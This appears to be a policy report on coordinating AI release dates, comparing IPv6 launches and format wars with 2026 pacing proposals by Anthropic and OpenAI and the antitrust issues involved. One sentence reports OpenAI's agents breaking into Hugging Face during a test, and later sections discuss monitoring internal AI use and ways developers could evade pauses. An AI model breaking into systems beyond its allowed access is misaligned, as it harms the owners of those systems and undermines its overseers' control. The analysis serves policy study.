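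In his slides *World IPv6 Day*, Google engineer Lorenzo Colitti (2010) reported that the wait was 20 seconds on Windows and up to 75 seconds on a Mac, for every connection. It affected about 0.03 percent of users, or 300,000 people for a site with a billion. When the Japanese site Biglobe added IPv6 a few years earlier, its page views immediately fell by 5 percent.

Facebook's *World IPv6 Day* called the situation a chicken-and-egg puzzle. Websites held back from IPv6 to avoid losing visitors, which left internet providers little reason to offer it. Donn Lee of Facebook and Colitti came up with a joint trial, according to CIO's *Facebook raring to give IPv6 a test flight*. Large websites would all turn on IPv6 for 24 hours on 8 June 2011. A user with a faulty connection would then find Google, Facebook and Yahoo slow on the same day, and would have less reason to blame or leave any one of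 them.

The companies spent months preparing. They warned affected users in advance and pointed them to a page that tested their connection. According to *IAB Plenary Tackles IPv6, Privacy Issues* (Marsan, 2011), Colitti told the meeting that Google had cut the failures by 80 to 90 percent by changing its Chrome browser to fall back to IPv4 quickly.

Nearly 400 organisations turned IPv6 on for their main services that day, according to a statement from the organiser, the Internet Society, in CircleID's *World IPv6 Day a Success, Demonstrated Global Readiness for IPv6, Says ISOC* (2011). There was no large-scale breakage. Facebook measured faulty connections at 0.02 percent of users, down from 0.03 percent before the event. Roberts, who worked for the Internet Society, found that about two thirds of some 430 monitored sites left IPv6 on afterwards. Roberts thought that the public date had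 sped up many organisations' work, and that participants liked to be seen alongside the industry's largest companies.

The trial limited a site's possible loss to one day, and the repairs and measurements stayed useful afterwards. Joining was therefore worthwhile even for a company that doubted the others would switch permanently.

But it solved only part of the problem. Yahoo turned IPv6 off again because only 0.229 percent of its users connected over IPv6 at the peak. About 0.022 percent had faulty connections, so about one user risked trouble for every ten who used IPv6, and most of those ten could have reached Yahoo over IPv4 anyway. Igor Gashinsky of Yahoo told Marsan's meeting that more people needed IPv6 access before the company would leave it on.

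World IPv6 Launch, on 6 June 2012, involved internet providers and home router makers as well as websites, and the change was permanent. According to the Internet Society, providers had to offer IPv6 to new customers by default and connect enough existing ones that 1 percent of their subscribers would use it. In *And So Begins World IPv6 Launch!*, York (2012) counted over 3,000 websites and over 60 network operators taking part.

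In the four years after the Launch, the share of Google's users who connected over IPv6 rose from less than 1 percent to over 12 percent, as Kruse reports in *Happy Launchiversary, IPv6! Celebrating 4 Years Since World IPv6 Launch*. The Launch doesn't account for all of this growth, since the shortage of addresses was also pushing providers toward IPv6. The change was still far slower than on the ARPANET, where the managers shut off the old system. After the Launch, a company could keep using IPv4 alone for as long as it liked.

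### Two pairs of rivals

Apple and Google make the software that runs almost all smartphones. On 10 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they announced a shared system that would let phones record other phones nearby, so that health authorities' apps could warn people who had been close to an infected person. Both companies released it on 20 May.

Neither company could have done much alone. Suppose that 60 percent of people carry Android phones, 40 percent carry iPhones, and people meet at random. A system that worked only between iPhones would record 16 percent of meetings (0.4 × 0.4), and two incompatible systems would together record 52 percent. A shared system could record all of them if everyone used it. Releasing first would have gained either company little, and neither was selling the system. The case shows that fierce competitors can agree on a joint release within weeks when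 they barely compete on the product.

The makers of high-definition video discs had much more at stake. Sony led the group behind Blu-ray, and Toshiba led the one behind HD DVD. Film studios and buyers would have been better off with one format, and the two groups discussed combining theirs in 2005 but failed to agree. HD DVD players went on sale in spring 2006, a few months before the first Blu-ray players, but Toshiba abandoned the format in February 2008, a month after Warner Bros. chose Blu-ray.

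Each group preferred a single format to a split market, but would earn more royalties if that format was its own. For example, if each group gets 10 when everyone adopts its format, 6 when everyone adopts the other's and 3 when the market splits, each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other concedes. A common date does not help until the parties have agreed on what to adopt. The ARPANET's hosts did not have to agree on a protocol, because the Defense Department had already chosen TCP/IP.

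### Why a common release date for AI is harder

The dates for TCP/IP and IPv6 were deadlines, so organisations could adopt the new standard earlier. Some did, but this gave their rivals no reason to panic. The organisers worried about late adopters, whom they could help with relays, exemptions and advice. A common release date for AI systems forbids moving early, and the party most likely to break it is a developer that is ready and expects to win customers by releasing first. Exempting that developer would defeat the purpose of a common date.

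Another difference is that each new IPv6 site made IPv6 more useful to the rest, whereas when one AI developer releases early, its rivals may lose customers and have more reason to hurry. Success with standards is therefore weak evidence that shared timing would work for a preemption problem such as the rush to release.

### Where AI practice does resemble a standard

AI developers also decide when to adopt shared safeguards and tests, and some of these decisions look more like the change to IPv6. Whether a decision does depends on what a developer gains by holding out after its rivals have adopted the measure.

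| Measure | A developer that adopts alone | A developer that holds out | Would a common date support itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One format for labelling AI-generated images | Few websites can read its labels | Websites cannot recognise its images | Probably, if websites want the labels |
| One safety test with published results | Buyers have nothing to compare its results with | It saves the cost of testing, but buyers may ask for results | Only if enough buyers ask |
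| Refusing certain risky requests | It loses some customers | It attracts customers whom its rivals refuse | No |

In the last row, holding out while a rival adopts the safeguard might bring a developer 12 instead of 6. That is more than the 10 from adopting together, so a developer would have reason to hold out even if it expected its rival to adopt, and the date would need to be enforced. A cloud company or a large government buyer could enforce it by refusing systems without the safeguard after that day, much as the ARPANET's managers blocked NCP.

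Developers could model the first two measures more directly on IPv6. They could all run a new safety test on their existing systems during the same week and treat the first results as a trial. A developer whose system did badly would be less exposed than if it had published its results alone, and the trial could reveal faults in the test before anyone relied on it. Developers that needed more time could receive public exemptions with end dates. However, the developers would first have to agree on a test, and each might favour one that suited its own systems, as the disc makers favoured their own formats.

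A common date can also slow adoption if it becomes a promise not to move sooner. The US government accused carmakers of making such a promise about emission controls. Developers could avoid this by setting a deadline and leaving everyone free to adopt the measure earlier.

Suppose a shared test takes two weeks, and every developer agrees to run it before any release after 1 March. A developer that would otherwise have skipped the test releases two weeks later, but its rivals do too, so it keeps its place in the release order. The agreement would provide some of the extra testing that a release tie is meant to allow. But the developer that finished first would still release first, and could gain by cutting short any testing the agreement did not cover.

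## AI developers: observed release timing and pacing proposals

AI developers often release new systems within days of one another, sometimes on the same day. No public evidence suggests that they agreed on any of these dates. In 2026 several of them proposed ways to slow down together, but the proposals mostly concern training, internal use or capability, and leave each company free to choose its release dates.

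### Releases that fell close together

The table lists some notable releases that came within a week of a rival's.

| Date | Systems | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 27 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 3 days |
| 25 March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and image generation in OpenAI's GPT-4o | Same day |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models | Same day |
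| 18 and 24 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 days |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Same day |

Developers release so many systems that some dates would match by chance. The Information's *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single month. If each of the three companies released four models on random days of a 30-day month, there would be 48 pairs of models from different companies, and an average of 1.6 pairs (48/30) would share a date. Major releases are rarer and would coincide less often, but a shared date is still weak evidence that one company was reacting to another.

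Reports that a company moved its release are more informative. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both planned their February 2026 releases for 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic then moved its own 15 minutes earlier. The change was too small to affect testing or harm the product, but like the queues outside the FDA, it suggests that companies will compete over very small differences in timing.

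A larger change came in December 2025, a few weeks after Google released Gemini 3. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later that month but brought it forward because of competitive pressure. A release tie is meant to prevent this kind of preemption, though The Verge did not establish that OpenAI cut any testing to meet the earlier date.

Developers also sometimes postpone releases without an agreement to do so, even though they want to be first. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the gpt-oss models for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back after publishing them. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety requirements, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on AI companies' safety proposals.

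### What being first has brought

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within about two weeks, it accounted for roughly 13 percent of business spending on AI, compared with 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to figures from the expense-management company Ramp cited in IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026). Astra also overtook Claude Fable on OpenRouter.

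These figures don't measure the value of being first, because customers may have preferred Astra for being newer, more capable or better promoted. Many observers had regarded Anthropic as the leader in business AI for months, so Astra's rise suggests that an early lead gave limited protection against a strong later product. That fits the OpenRouter data described earlier, in which Anthropic usually led in revenue without releasing first.

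To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher would need to compare systems of similar capability and price that were released at different times. Only a few such pairs appear each year, and each company keeps changing its prices and models. The size of the advantage from releasing first, which a release tie would have to reduce, is therefore still unknown.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives another reason to want the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards responsible practices, because job candidates and customers start asking those rivals for the same thing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a company can do this from second or joint first place, and Amodei concedes that it still works to some extent from behind. If so, a safety-minded developer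 would lose little of this influence by tying for first place.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

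Anthropic's policy of the same period had a similar clause. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Such a clause changes incentives much as an acceleration clause does in a drug settlement, since a rival that cuts its safeguards can expect others to follow. But this also means one careless developer can lead all the others to loosen their rules. A developer may also misjudge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, because it can't see much of the relevant testing and monitoring.

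### Four versions of coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more deliberate way to make one developer's conduct depend on another's. Under their scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a test, its developer pauses some research and development, and the other developers pause related work when they hear about it. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

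Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any member's model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

All four versions resemble the trigger with a grace period, except that a bad test result starts the wait and safety work ends it. The company with the most advanced model is the most likely to discover a danger, but it has an incentive not to, because reporting one would halt its own work and perhaps reduce its lead. Under the first two versions, it could avoid this by testing less rigorously. A common auditor makes that harder, and a legal duty also binds developers that would have refused to sign, at least within one country.

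A pause of this kind would delay releases only indirectly. If two developers paused when one was a month from finishing and the other two months, then resumed on the same day, they would still finish a month apart. The leader would keep its head start and much of its reason to hurry.

### From the July statement to the September essay

The debate about slowing down became urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Axios reported that, according to Altman, the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A single company can evidently pause when something goes badly wrong, but pausing before then is harder to justify to investors and staff.

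That month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the growth of capabilities. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, meaning ways to verify and govern a slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing these tools before the government became involved. State legislators also called for a pacing framework in a statement that the New York State Assembly posted. Neither group proposed a release date, and there was not yet a framework for developers to evade.

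Amodei set out a plan on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

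Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei expected parts of the second step to need government support because they were legally difficult. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the antitrust problem in June. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

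Less than a week after the essay, Reuters cited three unnamed sources in reporting that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times carried the story as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The story does not show that Anthropic was rushing, because it did not identify an earlier planned date that the company had moved forward. According to IT之家's summary, Anthropic was still assessing the model's safety while discussing the release, and declined to comment.

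It is also consistent to favour a joint slowdown and compete until one exists, as the original payoff table shows. The report fits that position, but it does not establish whether the fear of losing customers would have led Anthropic to test less.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for its rivals. The company had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

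*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted more time for security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. This delayed some launches. InfoQ adds that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing.

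Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. The rise might reflect other announcements that day, or a belief that the delay would do the company little harm. Still, it counts against the idea that investors always reward speed, and it suggests that developers may have less to fear from announcing a delay than they expect.

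#### The 14-day trial

After Anthropic finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety research once it has established that doing so is safe. The delay is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

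Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one Anthropic adopted. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of the competitive pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and the proposed law would let a regulator extend the 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait has the largest proportional effect when development is fastest. If every generation of models needs help from the one before it, a 14-day wait would limit a developer to 26 generations a year, even if all the other work took no time. A 60-day wait would limit it to six and a 90-day wait to four. The 14-day wait hardly matters while a generation takes several months. If a generation takes 120 days, the wait adds at most 12 percent to that time, and probably less because researchers can keep using the older model.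 If a generation took only 30 days, the wait could add up to 47 percent.

This measure limits the faster research that an unreleased system makes possible, a source of first-mover advantage that a release tie does not address. It does not restrict sales, since Anthropic could in principle sell a model to customers during the two weeks in which its own capability researchers may not use it. A developer following both rules would temporarily give up the research advantage and the sales advantage.

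The wait on internal use does not postpone release, so it also does not necessarily give a developer more time to build a hidden lead, the way a release tie can.

### OpenAI's capability limits

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes its two main ideas. Developers would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, which they could raise as safety improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

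On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. On the logarithmic scale that Pachocki used, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and later models below 0.8, according to InfoQ.

Suppose developers agreed not to go below 0.70 until they had a better way to monitor their models. The first to reach 0.70 would stop, and the others could catch up. If the whole group then moved on together, every developer waiting at 0.70 would be tied in capability at that point. If each developer could move on as soon as it met the monitoring condition itself, they would race to meet it. That might be a better race than the present one, provided they could not satisfy the condition with superficial work.

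Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss, another expression of perplexity, an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not capture much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit on perplexity would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it does not cover.

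The exchange also shows a possible drawback of pacing. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A rival that learns it is only slightly behind may speed up. But the models of hidden development support disclosure, and two competitors took a modest step towards it by publishing the same measurement within two weeks.

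### Whether government testing could serve as a common gate

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. This could provide a foundation for a release tie, because an outside party would see each finished system before customers did.

However, an equal wait for each system would not create a tie, just as equal delays on a stock exchange do not. If developer A hands over its model on 3 March and developer B hands over a comparable one on 20 March, a 30-day wait means A can release on 2 April and B on 19 April.

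Unequal waits could reverse the order. If the government finished with B's model after ten days, B would release on 30 March, three days before A. Developers would then have a reason to compete for quick reviews, perhaps by submitting systems that raised fewer questions. This could encourage them to build safer systems or to disclose less.

To turn access into a tie, the government would have to clear systems in groups. For example, it could let every system submitted in March go on sale on 30 April. A and B would release together, and neither would gain by submitting first. But A would wait 58 days, and a developer that was not quite ready on 31 March would have to choose between submitting an unfinished system and waiting for the next group. Developers would rush to submit instead of rushing to release, so the government would need to let them keep testing and improving their safeguards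 after they submitted.

Authority is another difficulty, because companies can decline to take part in a voluntary framework or give the government less than 30 days. But the government has had more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

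These episodes suggest that the US government could hold back an American developer's hosted system, which would reduce the reward for releasing before a shared date. They don't show that the government could treat competitors evenly. If officials cleared one company's model sooner for political reasons, the clearance process would itself give that company a first-mover advantage.

### The joint cryptography statement

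Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December 2026. They informed the US government beforehand and did not publish their methods. The statement was a coordinated disclosure, like the joint release of software patches, rather than a release tie, because neither company was putting a product on sale.

The case shows that the two rivals can agree on what to announce and when, but they had strong reasons to cooperate. A company that published the details early might have gained some credit for the discovery, but it would have endangered the public, including its own customers, and angered a government that was already involved. A developer that broke a release agreement would gain much more, and the immediate harm would be much harder to see.

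### Ways around the proposals

The table compares the proposals that would hold something back with a release tie.

| Measure | What it delays | Who controls the wait | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Research and development related to a danger | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Tests too weak to find the danger |
| Anthropic's training delay | Its next pretraining run | Anthropic | More training of existing models |
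| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model in capability research | Anthropic | Describing the work as safety research |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | The same, at every covered developer | A regulator | Using an unfinished version before training ends |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Progress beyond an agreed level | Not yet settled | Gains that the measure does not capture |
| US access before release | Release | The developer and the government | Shortening the access period |
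| Release tie | Release | The parties, or someone with authority over them | Private access for selected customers |

#### Limited previews

Anthropic's pause applies to general release, so it could allow a preview for selected customers. A preview may be useful for safety, because a small group can find problems before millions of people have access. It could also secure up to half the sales of a general release if the developer's largest customers bring in half its revenue. A release tie would have to treat such a preview as a release, or at least limit the number of customers and forbid the developer to charge them.

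#### Relabelled models

A rule that applies to each "new frontier model" gives developers a reason to call a new model an update. Version numbers don't help much, because companies choose them. Computing power is easier to count but is an increasingly poor guide to capability. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A developer that learned to get three times as much from each calculation could stay within a fixed limit on computing power and still build a model that would once have required three times that limit.

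A low threshold would catch more relabelled models, but also many companies that pose little competition to the leaders. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this objection to sample legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to InfoQ, he said the legislation defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about 1 percent of what the leading models now use, and that the cost of complying would fall hardest on small companies. Amodei maintains that Anthropic's proposals apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies.

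#### Hidden internal use

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not which model its researchers are using. Embedded evaluators could check the company's records of internal use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they also monitor how much AI research the company's AI systems carry out, how well people oversee those systems and how the company divides its computing power. A sudden increase in AI-led research during a 14-day wait would at least call for an explanation.

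Outside checks have limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. In a pacing agreement, rivals would have to rely on an evaluator's verdict without seeing the reasons for it. That could be enough for a simple question, such as whether a company used a certain model during a certain fortnight. It would be harder to accept for a judgement about how fast AI is speeding up research, which both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about.

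#### Stalling

A developer that is behind gains when the leaders wait, so it has a reason to prolong the wait. Under a capability limit, it could dispute whether the leaders' safeguards were good enough. Under a common release date, it could ask for more time, and one six-week extension could erase a six-week lag. Amodei's waiting period is harder to prolong because it starts when a developer finishes training its own model and lasts a set number of days. A rival can extend it only by persuading the regulator.

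#### Developers outside the agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their proposals on the same day, but Google had not joined either. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough because one careless company can endanger everyone, and that the law must eventually bind all frontier developers.

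American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) are only some months behind. Amodei hopes for agreements with China. According to ABC News, he thinks the easiest to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects joint testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement to be harder still.

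Delays in release and delays in training would affect an outside competitor differently. Suppose the members of an agreement are four months ahead of an outsider. If they hold every finished system for one month but keep developing at full speed, the lead that customers see will shrink to three months and stay there. If they instead postpone the training of each generation by six weeks and the outsider never slows down, the delays add up, and the third one uses up the whole lead. A release tie would therefore be easier to sustain against outsiders than repeated training delays, but it would do less to slow the development of dangerous capabilities.

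## Antitrust law on agreed release dates

Developers that trusted each other and could detect cheating might still be unable to adopt a release tie, because an agreement between competitors about when to sell can be illegal. In the United States, the main obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two main ways:

- They treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se. A court condemns these without asking why the companies made them or whether they did any harm.
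- They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

Section 1 covers only agreements. A developer that decides alone to test its system for another year does not violate it.

### When a date limits output

If developers A and B agree not to release before 1 March, customers can buy neither system in February. The agreement therefore limits output for a month, even if both developers sell as much as they like afterwards.

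Courts have disagreed about how serious such limits are. Car dealers around Detroit agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some evenings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, treated the shorter hours as a cut in output, and an appeals court largely upheld its decision in 1992. But in 1918 the Supreme Court allowed the Chicago Board of Trade to stop members from changing their bids for some grain between trading sessions. That rule had little effect on prices and moved business into the public market.

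Felstead argues that a coordinated pause looks like an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. A release tie restricts less because development continues, but a court could still treat it as an output limit.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers would be making almost the same argument if they defended a release tie by saying that competition makes AI unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers.

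Developers might do better to argue that a tie improves competition. In 1999 the Supreme Court required a closer look at a dental association's limits on advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims. AI customers also cannot see how well a developer has tested its system. A tie could shift competition from speed to quality, as batch auctions shift it from speed to price. The developers would still need evidence that customers benefited, and a court might ask why they could not just publish their test results.

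### Carmakers and pollution controls

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The carmakers had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls. According to the complaint, they also agreed on uniform dates for announcing and installing new controls, which is very close to a release tie.

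The government alleged that in 1961 the carmakers agreed to wait until 1963 to install a device that captured engine fumes outside California, although they could have installed it nationwide on 1962 models. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. The state approved devices from independent manufacturers, and this competition led the carmakers to fit their own controls to 1966 models, before the government sued.

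The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the court did not decide whether they had broken the law. The decree barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls, limited their exchange of confidential information and restricted their joint statements to regulators. It also required them to license existing patents royalty-free.

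The alleged agreement delayed a cleaner product, whereas an AI release tie would delay a product to make it safer. That difference could help the developers under the rule of reason, but not if the court applied the per se rule.

### The European truck cartel

In July 2016, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the truck makers MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF had colluded from 1997 to 2011. They coordinated list prices, the timing of new technologies for meeting the Euro III to Euro VI emission standards, and how they passed the costs of those technologies on to customers. Coordinating the timing reduced the pressure on each manufacturer to compete by offering cleaner trucks before the law required them.

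The companies admitted their involvement and settled, and the Commission imposed fines of €2.93 billion. Scania refused to settle. The Commission fined it €880 million in 2017, and Scania lost its final appeal in 2024. Because the cartel also covered prices, the fines do not show what an agreement on timing alone would have cost.

MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. The United States also offers leniency to the first company that confesses. Each developer in a secret release tie would therefore have an incentive to report the others before they reported it. A public tie would remove that incentive but give plaintiffs the evidence they needed.

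### The 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They bring a single claim under section 1, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models and so restrained output and quality (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss), and want to represent other subscribers.

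The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' public replies as acceptance. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". The complaint also alleges that company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

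Public agreement with an essay is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, for example, did not require OpenAI to slow down. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust complaints to include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct. The meetings could be stronger evidence, depending on what the representatives discussed. If the developers had signed a release tie, the plaintiffs could have cited the agreed date.

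The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss. They argue that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. If this made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million a year, and treble damages would be $360 million. But the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale. To calculate a loss, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have become.

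In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to private agreements that replace competition, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

By 3 October, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint, and the court had not allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

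### The request for an exemption

In the September essay, Amodei said that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Stan explains that the complaint cites this request and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead. If courts accept that reasoning, other companies may hesitate to ask publicly whether a safety plan is legal.

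Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A narrower exemption, covering only safety discussions, would let developers compare test results, but they might still break the law by agreeing on a release date.

The administration accuses the companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they want to protect themselves from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had made a similar point on 15 September, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for an exemption and new regulations together, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. He was expressing a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

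Huamani reports that President Trump also rejected calls for regulation, and that the Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics outside the government, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Ferguson's concern applies more to a costly licensing system than to a voluntary release tie. If only the leading developers agreed to wait, newcomers would have more time to catch up. But regular meetings about release dates would give the leaders a chance to discuss prices or customers, so an antitrust exemption would have to exclude those subjects.

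#### The review of federal guidance

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI developers, and suggests that the agencies could use new guidelines to explain when a coordinated pause would come under the rule of reason.

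Guidelines would show developers how the two agencies intended to act, but would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. State attorneys general could also sue. The September lawsuit could therefore continue even if the agencies published favourable guidance.

### Why an enforceable agreement is easier to prove

Felstead's central argument is that the features that make a pause work also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. For a pause to work, developers need a clear commitment, notice of each other's problems, a way to verify compliance and consequences for defection. Suppose developers A and B agree that either will pay $500 million if it releases before 1 March. The penalty makes their commitment to wait more credible, but the contract also gives a plaintiff written evidence of the parties, the date and the penalty.

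Legal risk can stop developers from agreeing at all. In the payoff table for A and B, each gains 3 if both wait instead of racing. If a developer expects the legal consequences of an agreement to outweigh that gain, it is better off racing. Felstead points out that those consequences could include years of litigation even if the developers eventually won.

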